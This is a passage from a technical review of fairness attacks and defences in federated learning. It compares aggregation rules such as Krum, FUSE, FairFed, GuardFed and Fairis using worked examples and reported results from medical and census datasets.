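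Rance's dissertation also gives a formal theorem, but its proof is less convincing than the OR example. The proof uses a model with one parameter $w$ that predicts $wx$, in a task where the right answer is always $x$. An honest client has two copies of the example $x=0.5$, $y=0.5$. A dishonest client has $x=0.5$ twice, with the impossible answers 3 and −2. (The dissertation has 2 and −3, a sign error.) Each client's answers average 0.5, so the slope of the mean squared error is $0.5w-0.5$ for both, and they send identical updates. No server could tell the two clients' updates apart, but it wouldn't need to, since they have the same effect on the model. In the OR example, accepting the update does harm in one of the two tasks. Rance acknowledges that he has not proved the result for an arbitrary set of attacks.

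The argument shows that some cases are undecidable, but not how common they are. Suppose a network of 10,000 clients has ten attackers and 500 honest clients with unusual data, and the server can't tell these 510 apart. Rejecting them all would exclude 50 honest clients for every attacker. Accepting them all could be worse, because a single attacker can replace the whole model if the server simply averages the updates.

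### How often do honest clients look malicious?

When clients hold similar data, these defences can do little harm. On Adult, which Rance and Svoboda divided at random, Krum widened the gap between low- and high-earning women by 1.95 percentage points and the trimmed mean widened it by 0.53, without any attack. (The paper's text swaps the two figures.) Krum's model missed about ten more of the 590 high-earning women in the test set than plain averaging did, and the trimmed mean's model missed about two more. In Rance's plot of the updates from this task, the malicious ones formed a clearly separate group.

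Clients planting a backdoor were much harder to distinguish from honest clients when the honest clients held unusual data. Rance and Svoboda plotted models from a handwritten-digit task in which some honest clients had only zeros and ones and other clients were planting a backdoor. These two groups' models overlapped, although the researchers warn that a two-dimensional plot exaggerates the problem.

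Wang and colleagues recorded which clients the server rejected in their 200-client backdoor experiment with Southwest Airlines planes. Besides the attacker, ten honest clients had photographs of the planes, with correct labels. If Krum had chosen clients at random, those ten would have made up about 5% of its choices, but it never chose any of them. Multi-Krum sometimes chose them, but only in rounds where several of them took part, as expected from a rule that counts neighbours.

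Attackers can avoid rejection by making their updates look ordinary, which honest clients have no reason to do. In the same study, attackers that carefully limited the size of their updates got past every defence tested. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger, because it accepted the backdoored model and discarded the honest ones. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that distance-based rules fail against fairness attacks because an attacker that keeps its model's accuracy near normal doesn't look like an outlier. However, equally accurate models can have very different parameters, so an attacker would also have to keep its parameters close to the honest ones to evade these rules.

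Rare data can also suffer when every client has the same mix of data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) studies a system that added noise for privacy and took the median of the clients' values for each parameter. It reports that fairness collapsed even though the data were evenly mixed across clients. The study uses only one dataset and calls for measures that can distinguish failures of the method from a shortage of examples.

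### Which hospitals lose influence

The most detailed evidence about real institutions comes from *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, November 2026). It tested eight rules for combining client updates on three medical datasets, each split by source: heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). The 54,214 training runs included some in which every client was honest but the server still defended against one attacker.

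The table shows the results of those honest runs when the server used the median instead of an average, with every hospital counting equally. An influence of 1 means that a hospital affected the model as much as its equal share would suggest. The last column gives accuracy for heart disease, accuracy averaged over lesion types for skin, and, for breast cancer, how often the model ordered two patients' survival times correctly.

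| Dataset | Most discounted | Its share of the data | Its influence | Result for the worst-served hospital or region, average → median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6.2% | 0.49 | 66.6% → 69.8% |
| Breast cancer | Southern US | 18.0% | 0.64 | 64.3% → 65.6% |
| Skin lesions | Centre 0 | 53.4% | 0.48 | 43.8% → 37.1% |

The median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates lay far from the others, whatever their size. This was the smallest hospital in the heart data, with 30 patients in the training set, but the largest in the skin data, with more than half of all the images. The smallest hospital in the skin data gained influence, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under one of the rules.

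These results support the claim that such defences discount honest clients for being unusual. They also show that unusual clients aren't always small, and that a loss of influence doesn't always hurt the worst-served hospital. On the heart data, that hospital's accuracy rose by about three points even though the server discounted the Swiss hospital by half.

Krum did much worse, reducing average accuracy on the skin data from 49.6% to 23.2%. On the breast cancer data, about 73% of the time it chose the update from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, and the model's score fell from 82.0% to 69.0%. It couldn't run on the heart data because it needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

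Giving larger hospitals more weight in the median created a different problem. A weighted median is found by sorting the values and adding up their weights in that order until they reach half the total. Centre 0 had 53.4% of the weight, so the median was always its value, and the other five centres had practically no influence. Centre 1's accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average.

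Malkani also ran training without each hospital in turn, to separate the harm done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When Cleveland, which held 41% of the heart data, turned malicious under the unweighted median, accuracy fell by about 19 points, almost all of it because Cleveland's records were missing. A server that wrongly excluded an honest Cleveland would lose about as much accuracy, so in a small consortium a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack.

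One of the attacks hid its values within the normal spread of the honest ones. On the heart data, it barely changed the worst-served honest hospital's accuracy under an unweighted average, but lowered it by 9.5 points when the median was used as a defence.

The study used simple models and general attacks. It shows what the defences do to honest hospitals, but not how they would perform against a deliberate fairness attack.

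### What changes if the server has trusted data

Rance and Svoboda limit their claim to "unsupervised" detectors, which have no labelled examples to check against. In the OR task, a single trusted example of [0,1] would be enough for the server to confirm that client 6 was right. The fourth premise is therefore necessary, but it isn't always realistic. An operator that wants to protect accuracy for women can often collect some labelled records of women. The premise is more plausible for rare data, especially if only one client has any. If one company holds all the records on a drug, the server would have to check that company's updates against data supplied by the company itself.

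FUSE, a defence that Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, does not rely on this premise. It gives the server 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class, or 200 for CIFAR-10. In each round, the server calculates how the current model would change if it trained on each class alone. It then looks for the mixture of these changes, with no negative amounts, that comes closest to a client's update. A client with a high loss may send a long update, but that update should still be a mixture of this kind.

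Suppose two classes have reference changes (1, 0) and (0, 1). An honest client with a high loss sends (3, 1), which is exactly three parts of the first change and one part of the second. An attacker sends (−1, 1). The closest permitted mixture is (0, 1), which leaves half of the squared length of the attacker's update unexplained. FUSE first rejects updates whose amounts add up to far more than is typical, then those with the largest unexplained part.

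Sun and colleagues tested it on four datasets against seven general attacks, with ten honest and four malicious updates per round. They measured how often each defence rejected the fifth of honest updates with the highest losses:

| Dataset | Length filter: honest high-loss updates rejected | FUSE: honest high-loss updates rejected | FUSE: malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
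| MNIST, handwritten digits | 35.7% | 1.7% | 96.1% |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 24.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| AGNews, news articles | 22.2% | 9.7% | 85.7% |

The length filter, an earlier method called H-nobs, rejects long updates. It caught only 61–69% of malicious updates and rejected far more honest ones.

The averages for AGNews do not show that FUSE rejected none of the malicious updates from one attack, which stays within the normal spread of honest updates. The figures imply that it rejected 68% of the honest high-loss updates instead. The server also has to decide in advance how many updates to reject. In a test on MNIST, Sun and colleagues kept this number at four while reducing the number of attackers from four to none. In the worst case, the share of the honest clients' fairness weighting that survived the screening fell from 84% to 61%.

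FUSE can reject most attacks and keep most high-loss clients. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, which assumes the server lacks information that FUSE's server has. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that FUSE can't identify a malicious update that is a plausible mixture of classes. Such an attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% in clean training.

It also assumes that clients hold different proportions of the same classes, and that examples of a class look alike everywhere. The OR example breaks the second assumption, because [1,0] and [0,1] both belong to class 1 but client 6 has only [0,1]. If all the trusted examples of class 1 were [1,0], the server would have no reference for client 6's update and might reject it. A hospital whose patients have an unusual form of a common disease could have the same problem.

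Sun and colleagues didn't test FUSE against fairness attacks, but it should be able to detect the update prediction attack, because subtracting the honest clients' expected training amounts to sending a negative quantity of the harmed classes. A malicious client that simply trained on its favoured classes would send a valid mixture of classes and could go undetected, although it would affect the average much less.

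### Accepting every client but limiting its weight

FairMean, from September 2026, doesn't try to identify attackers. Zheng and colleagues keep every update and give high-loss clients more weight, as q-FFL does, but only up to a limit. A client with loss $z$ multiplies its gradient by

$$1+\kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau},$$

where $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are positive numbers chosen in advance. The weight starts at 1 and never exceeds $1+\kappa$. With $\kappa=\tau=1$, a loss of 1 gives a weight of 1.5 and a loss of 10 gives 1.91. Under q-FFL with $q=1$, the weights would be 1 and 10, so a client whose loss is high because its labels are false could dominate the average.

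These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned clients out of ten. Accuracy is for honest clients only:

| Method | Random false labels: average | Random false labels: worst client | Systematic false labels: average | Systematic false labels: worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.6% | 37.6% | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| q-FFL | 60.6% | 46.3% | 62.7% | 38.4% |
| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 32.7% | 0.5% | 34.3% | 8.7% |
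| FairMean | 61.5% | 52.0% | 61.4% | 51.0% |

FairMean had the best result for the worst-served client under both attacks, though another method, AdaFed, was only 0.4 points behind under systematic false labels. Without an attack, the worst-served client had 55.9% accuracy with FairMean and 57.2% with q-FFL.

The impossibility argument applies to detectors that accept or reject updates, so it doesn't rule out a method that accepts every update and limits the damage, though some damage would remain. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on how far training can end up from a solution for the honest clients, and the part of this bound due to the attack grows with the square of the poisoned share. In the OR setting, FairMean would keep client 6's update, so it would also learn the false answer in the task where client 6 is the attacker.

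FairMean also assumes a much weaker attacker than Rance and Svoboda do. Its poisoned clients have false labels but otherwise follow the rules, including a limit on their own weight that each client applies before sending its update. A client that controls what it sends can ignore this limit. The server then takes a plain average, so the update prediction attack should work against FairMean much as it does against FedAvg.

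## Defences that measure each update's effect on group fairness

A server with labelled examples can test whether a client's model treats groups unequally, rather than measure how unusual the update is. Rance and Svoboda tried a simple version, which they call unfair-update detection. The server measures how each submitted model would affect fairness between predefined groups and rejects clients whose models significantly reduce it.

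On CIFAR-10, their attack widened the accuracy disparity by only 0.34 points under this defence, compared with about six points under Krum. The paper doesn't report overall accuracy for this test, and a small disparity can hide a large loss of accuracy, as it did under Krum. The test was also undemanding, since an attack that ruins eight of the ten classes is easy to detect.

### An honest client that makes the model less fair for a while

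Rance and Svoboda also show how this defence can reject an honest client. The task is XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. All six clients are honest, and their data are divided like this:

| | [0,0] → 0 | [1,0] → 1 | [1,1] → 0 | [0,1] → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients 1 to 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |
| Client 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Without a defence, the model learned all four answers. With unfair-update detection, accuracy on client 6's data ended at 75%, because the model never learned [0,1]. Accuracy for the other clients was 100%, and overall accuracy was 96%.

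According to Rance and Svoboda, a client with new data may have to make the model less accurate or less fair at first, and the server then rejects its update. The properties of XOR suggest why. The three common inputs fit the rule "answer 1 if the first input is 1 and the second is 0", and a single straight line can separate the ones from the zeros. No straight line can do this for all four inputs, so to learn the fourth, the network has to reorganise what it has learned, and it may get some common inputs wrong on the way. If the server rejects the first step, the client has to start again from the same place in the next round.

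The paper attributes the problem to "the attack's greedy setup", but the rest of that sentence describes the defence. The server is the greedy one, because it selects the clients whose models are fairest in the next round without considering which would lead to the fairest final model. It could judge clients over several rounds instead, but then it would have to let their updates into the model before knowing whether they were harmful.

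A less drastic option is to change the weights of updates instead of rejecting them. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, let the server test each client's model on its own labelled examples, one class at a time. Client $d$ gets the score

$$S_d=\sum_k\left[\max\!\Big(1,\Big(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\Big)\cdot\frac{s_1(\bar L_k-L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}+C s_1\right],$$

where $L_{k,d}$ is its loss on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ is the average client's loss on that class and $\bar L$ is the average loss on all classes. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how much the losses vary, and $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ are settings. A client gains weight if it does better than the average client, especially on a class that the others find hard. With $s_2=3$, the starting value in the tests, a class with twice the average loss counts eight times as much. The last term gives an average client a positive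 score, so a client can be somewhat worse than average and still have influence.

In one CIFAR-10 test, 70% of clients had no examples of two classes. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero under most methods, but models trained with FedVal learned them. On handwritten characters, FedVal raised accuracy on lower-case letters, the least common kind, from 32% to 53%. Testing each update can therefore help clients with rare data, provided the server has examples of that kind of data. Valadi and colleagues did not test FedVal on a problem like XOR or against a deliberate fairness attack.

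### FairFed and FairTrade

FairFed needs no data on the server. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, designed it for networks in which each client already corrects its own training for bias. In every round, it works as follows:

1. Each client measures the fairness of the current global model on its own data, which gives its local score $F_k$.
2. The server works out the global score $F$ over all clients' data taken together.
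3. Each client calculates its gap, $\Delta_k=|F-F_k|$.
4. A client's weight goes up if its gap is below the average gap $\bar\Delta$ and down if it is above:

$$\bar\omega_k^{t}=\bar\omega_k^{t-1}-\beta(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta).$$

The weights start at the FedAvg values, and $\beta$ controls how fast they change. Suppose three clients have equal weights and gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40. The average gap is 0.20, so with $\beta=1$ the weights become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13.

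The global score is exact. In the earlier example, two banks each had an equal opportunity difference of zero. The first bank approved all of its deserving applicants, who made up 90% of the deserving applicants in group 0 and 10% of those in group 1 across both banks, so it would contribute 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 to the global score. The second bank approved half of its deserving applicants and would contribute 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.40. The total is 0.40, the true difference across both banks. But both local scores are zero, so both differ from the global score by 0.40. FairFed therefore leaves the banks' weights the same and cannot correct this kind of unfairness, even though it can measure it.

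Without attackers, FairFed helped most when the groups were unevenly spread across clients. On the Adult data in that setting, it reduced the equal opportunity difference from 0.174 to 0.017, while the clients' own corrections without FairFed's weights reduced it to 0.052 at best. Another method, FedFB, came close with 0.019, but its clients must send the server the model's performance on each group in their data. The improvement was smaller in a test that treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients, where the difference fell from 0.062 to 0.050.

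FairFed is limited as a defence because it never tests what a client sends. The local score depends on the client's data and the global model, so an attacker with ordinary data gets an ordinary weight. When clients hold similar data, their gaps are about equal and FairFed is almost the same as FedAvg.

*FairTrade* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) changes how clients train instead of how the server weights them. Each client trains under a fairness constraint, and the method searches for a good compromise between fairness and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. It uses balanced accuracy because ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

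Kasyap and colleagues tested both methods on Adult against the attack that rewards unfairness during training. Each cell gives accuracy and then the parity gap:

| Division of the data | Malicious clients | FairFed | FairTrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 70.8%; 0.368 | 70.8%; 0.020 |
| Random | One of ten | 72.3%; 0.442 | 70.0%; 0.049 |
| Random | Two of ten | 71.4%; 0.498 | 69.7%; 0.084 |
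| By attribute | None | 70.8%; 0.324 | 75.3%; 0.045 |
| By attribute | One of ten | 64.4%; 0.605 | 70.3%; 0.067 |
| By attribute | Two of ten | 51.5%; 0.983 | 57.8%; 0.085 |

With one malicious client and randomly divided data, the parity gap was 0.442 under FairFed and 0.049 under FairTrade. Most of this difference existed before the attack, which added 0.074 under FairFed and 0.029 under FairTrade. The increase was smaller under FairTrade, probably because its honest clients push the model back towards equal treatment whenever the attacker makes it less fair. But with two malicious clients and data divided by attribute, accuracy under FairTrade fell from 75.3% to 57.8%, so a low parity gap no longer indicated a good model.

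The comparison may also be unfair to FairFed. Without an attack, its parity gap was 0.368, almost the same as the 0.371 that Kasyap and colleagues found under FedAvg. When Ezzeldin and colleagues spread the Adult data evenly across clients, FairFed reduced the gap from 0.177 to 0.108. The clients' own corrections achieved the same reduction without FairFed's weights, so Kasyap and colleagues may have run FairFed without those corrections.

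### FairGuard and GuardFed

FairGuard (2025), by Sheng, Yang and Bao, was designed to counter attackers who falsify the sensitive attribute in their data. As Li and colleagues describe it, the server runs the clients' models on randomly generated inputs and clusters the models by their results to decide which to trust. The server therefore needs no labelled records, but it also can't check whether any of the models' answers are right.

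GuardFed, which Li and colleagues proposed in November 2025, gives the server a small set of real records, equal to 1% of the training data. The server uses them to generate synthetic records equal to another 4%, by copying the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. It then trains a reference model on all of these records, with weights that make group and outcome statistically independent. Each client's update has to pass a combined test:

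- The fairness index, $\text{Fair}_n$, is the equal opportunity difference of the client's model on the server's records.
- The deviation index, $\text{Dev}_n$, is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference model's update, or zero if the cosine is negative.

The server multiplies them into a trust score,

$$\text{Trust}_n=\text{Dev}_n\cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_n},$$

and averages only the updates whose score is above a threshold. Suppose two clients have a deviation index of 0.8 and the server sets $\tau=5$. A fairness index of 0.05 gives a trust score of 0.62, while an index of 0.40 gives 0.11. A larger $\tau$ makes the test stricter. At $\tau=50$, the first client's score would also drop, to 0.07, and in Li and colleagues' tests the model broke down at this setting under attack.

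These are results on the COMPAS data, unevenly divided and with 20% of clients malicious. The hybrid uses FairGuard to pick clients and FLTrust, an older method that compares updates with one trained by the server, to weight them. Each cell gives accuracy and the equal opportunity difference:

| Defence | No attack | Reversed attributes | Split dual-facet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | 66.3%; 0.066 | 61.7%; 0.330 | 53.5%; 0.076 |
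| FairGuard | 65.5%; 0.144 | 65.3%; 0.116 | 54.3%; 0.040 |
| Hybrid | 64.2%; 0.167 | 63.8%; 0.154 | 63.7%; 0.239 |
| GuardFed | 66.1%; 0.047 | 65.2%; 0.004 | 65.8%; 0.055 |

In these experiments, every method included local corrections for bias, so their absence can't explain FairFed's failure. FairGuard stopped the attack it was designed for but not the distorted updates in the dual-facet attack, which reduced accuracy to 54%. GuardFed preserved both accuracy and fairness under all the attacks. It still worked when half the clients were malicious, with an equal opportunity difference of about 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.08 on Adult.

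GuardFed's model was fairer under the reversed-attribute attack than without an attack. The attack is very unlikely to have improved fairness, so differences of a few hundredths in this table are probably noise.

GuardFed had one large advantage in the tests because the server's real records came from the same dataset as the clients' records. An operator who collects records separately may get records from different kinds of people. The deviation index also brings back the problem of honest clients with rare data, because their updates can differ in direction from those of a reference model trained without such data.

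### Fairis

In Fairis, from August 2026, each client trains its model, measures the equal opportunity difference on its own data and sends the result to the server with its update. Trivedi and colleagues turn these scores, $F_k$, into weights:

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)}.$$

$\eta$ must be greater than 1, and a value close to 1 penalises bias most. Suppose one client has a score of 0.85, two others have 0.22 each, and $\eta=1.01$. Subtracting each score from $\eta$ gives 0.16, 0.79 and 0.79, which add up to 1.74, so the biased client gets 0.16/1.74, or about 9% of the weight, and the others get about 45% each. With $\eta=1.32$, the biased client would get about 18%.

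The properties that Trivedi and colleagues prove follow from simple algebra, and they also checked the main proofs with the proof assistant Lean:

- If the other scores stay the same, a client's weight falls as its own score rises. The combined weight of a group of malicious clients, if they are a minority, also falls as any member's score rises.
- Every client keeps some weight, because no score can be higher than 1 and $\eta$ is greater than 1.
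- No client with a positive score can get as much weight as it would with a score of zero.
- If the server shortens every update to a length of at most $C$, a client with weight $\omega_0$ can move the global model by at most $\omega_0C$ in a round.

These properties limit the attacker's influence, but don't guarantee that the model will be fair. In the main tests, one of three clients was malicious and put a weight of 2 on unfairness in its training objective. The clients shared only the first two layers of a network and kept the rest private, so the set-up differed from ordinary federated learning. Each cell gives the attacker's weight and then the average equal opportunity difference of the honest clients' models:

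| Dataset | Equal weights | FairFed | Fairis, $\eta=1.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 33.3%; 0.420 | 38.0%; 0.356 | 0.5%; 0.386 |
| Taiwan Credit | 33.3%; 0.542 | 0.0%; 0.466 | 4.8%; 0.409 |
| Adult | 33.3%; 0.479 | 18.0%; 0.499 | 18.3%; 0.510 |

Fairis cut the attacker's weight on all three datasets, but Taiwan Credit was the only one where the honest clients' models were clearly fairer than under both alternatives. On Adult, they were slightly less fair than with equal weights. For German Credit, the paper gives Fairis's result as 0.364 in the text but 0.386 in the results table. Each average comes from three runs, and the results vary widely between runs.

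Fairis also worked against the attack that was hardest to notice, the one on Taiwan Credit with a weight of 0.5 on unfairness, and reduced the attacker's share to 19.8%. On Adult, however, attackers that used weights of up to 1 got slightly more than a third. This can happen because the formula can also be written as

$$\omega_k=\frac1K+\frac{\bar F-F_k}{K\eta-\sum_jF_j},$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $\bar F$ is their average score. A client gets more than an equal share whenever its score is below average. The honest clients on Adult had high scores themselves, so the attacker looked fair by comparison.

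Trivedi and colleagues chose to use each client's score instead of FairFed's gap between that score and the global score, because an attacker can exploit the gap. If the attacker's score matches the global score, its gap is zero and its weight grows even though its model is biased. In a calculated example with two honest clients whose scores were 0.10 and 0.85, the attacker took all of the weight within four rounds. The effect was smaller in real experiments. On German Credit, the attacker's weight rose from 34.2% to 34.9%, and to match the global score it had to reduce its model's equal opportunity difference to 0.145, compared with 0.696 for an attacker that tried to maximise it. The gain is small when the honest clients are fair, because the score to match is then close to zero.

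These tests also used a modified version of FairFed. Each client scored its own trained model instead of the global model, and the server averaged the local scores instead of calculating the exact global score. This version can penalise an attacker for sending a biased model, which the original can't do.

### What happens if the attacker lies about its score

Fairis assumes that every client reports its score honestly. If the client with a score of 0.85 reported 0 instead, its difference would be 1.01 out of a total of 2.59, and its weight would rise from about 9% to about 39%, more than the one third it would have with equal weights. The two honest clients would drop to about 30% each.

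A client willing to send a harmful model has no obvious reason to tell the truth about its score. Trivedi and colleagues call the assumption that clients report truthfully their sharpest limitation. They point out that verifying who sent a score doesn't show that the sender calculated it correctly. They are working on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a client show it did the calculation correctly without revealing its data. Even then, the client might calculate the score correctly on records that it chose or invented to make its model look fair.

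A fairness score can also be wrong when the client reports it honestly. Clients in Fairis score their models on the same records they trained on, and a model that has memorised those records makes no mistakes on them. This happened on German Credit with ten clients and no attacker. The scores were zero, although the average equal opportunity difference on held-out records was 0.112. Fairis therefore gave every client the same weight.

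### Which groups to test

The defences differ in which model they test and whose data they use:

| Defence | Model tested | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair-update detection | Each client's | Labelled examples on the server |
| FedVal | Each client's | Labelled examples on the server |
| GuardFed | Each client's | Real and synthetic records on the server |
| FairGuard | Each client's | Random inputs |
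| Fairis | Each client's own | The client's records |
| FairFed | The global model | All clients' records |

FairTrade is not in the table because it doesn't screen clients, but its fairness constraint also requires someone to choose the groups.

Every defence in the table, except possibly FairGuard, needs someone to name the groups or classes before training. The wrong choice can hide the damage. For example, a server that compared only accuracy for women and men would have missed the Census attack.

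Choosing more groups and measures reduces this risk, but the server then needs examples of every group and has fewer of each. GuardFed, FairFed and Fairis also assume that the sensitive attribute has only two values. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that researchers have not yet systematically explored attributes with more values.

### How many examples the server needs

Suppose the server has 40 labelled examples from a small group, and a model's true accuracy on that group is 90%. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

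$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{40}}\approx0.047,$$

or about 5 percentage points. There is a 21% chance that the model gets six or more of the 40 wrong, which would put its measured accuracy at 85% or lower. If the true accuracy for the rest of the population is also 90%, a perfectly fair model could easily appear to have a disparity of five points. The server would need 900 examples from the group to bring the standard error down to one point.

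The equal opportunity difference needs even more data because it only uses people whose true answer is positive. If they make up half of the 40, the standard error is 6.7 points at the same accuracy.

If the real records on GuardFed's server amount to 1% of the standard Adult training set, the server has about 326 of them, and only about 12 would be of women who earn over $50,000. A different prediction for one of these women would change the group's measured true positive rate by about eight percentage points. The synthetic records don't solve this problem, because the server generates them from the same 326 people. Li and colleagues found that as the server's total data rose from 4% to 10% of the dataset, the equal opportunity difference on Adult under attack fell from about 0.07 to 0.01.

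FedVal needed very few examples in Valadi and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict this. One image per class was enough against an attack on overall accuracy. When malicious clients labelled horses as deer, FedVal needed 75 images in all, or 7.5 per class. But these attacks produce large errors, which even a small sample can reveal. FedVal also uses the loss, which shows how far off an answer was as well as whether it was wrong.

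It also helps that the server tests all the models on the same examples, because a sample that contains difficult cases lowers every model's accuracy. Suppose two models are equally accurate and disagree on 5% of cases. With 40 shared examples, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 3.5 points, compared with 6.7 points with a separate sample of 40 for each model.

Comparing clients with one another therefore requires less data than setting an absolute limit on unfairness. But if the server keeps using the same 40 examples, more rounds won't correct an unrepresentative sample, and clients whose models happen to suit those examples will have an advantage throughout training.

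FairFed largely avoids this problem for its global score, because it adds up results from every client's records. With ten clients that each held about a hundred high-earning women, as in the Census test, the score would be based on about a thousand of them. The server could not get such a large sample without collecting it or trusting the clients.

### Secure aggregation

The server has to see each client's model to test it. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In a standard version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

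Suppose three clients want to send 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. The first and second agree on 7, the first and third on 4, and the second and third on 9:

| Client | Update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | +7 + 4 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −7 + 9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −4 − 9 | −13.2 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct total. In practice, the clients choose them from such a large range that the server can learn nothing from a single masked update.

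Unfair-update detection, FedVal, FairGuard and GuardFed can't work as designed in this setting, because the server has no individual models to test. The server can still measure the fairness of the combined model and go back to an earlier version if it finds a problem. But it can't identify which client's update caused the problem, so the same client could attack again in the next round.

FairFed works with secure aggregation. Each client multiplies its update by its weight, and the server receives only the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights. Ezzeldin and colleagues chose this design so that the server would learn nothing about any one client's mix of groups. But a malicious client could give itself any weight, or falsify its contribution to the global score, and the server would have no way to check.

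Trivedi and colleagues say that Fairis could also work this way if the clients' scores were aggregated securely. Clients now send their scores openly, so the server learns which of them have the most biased models. But the limit on how far an attacker can move the global model depends on the server shortening long updates, which it can't do if it can't see them. Each client would have to shorten its own update, and a malicious client could skip that step unless it had to prove that its update was short enough.

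An operator has to choose between testing updates and hiding them. If the server can see individual updates, it can look for unfair models, but it can also learn private information about honest clients, such as words they have typed.
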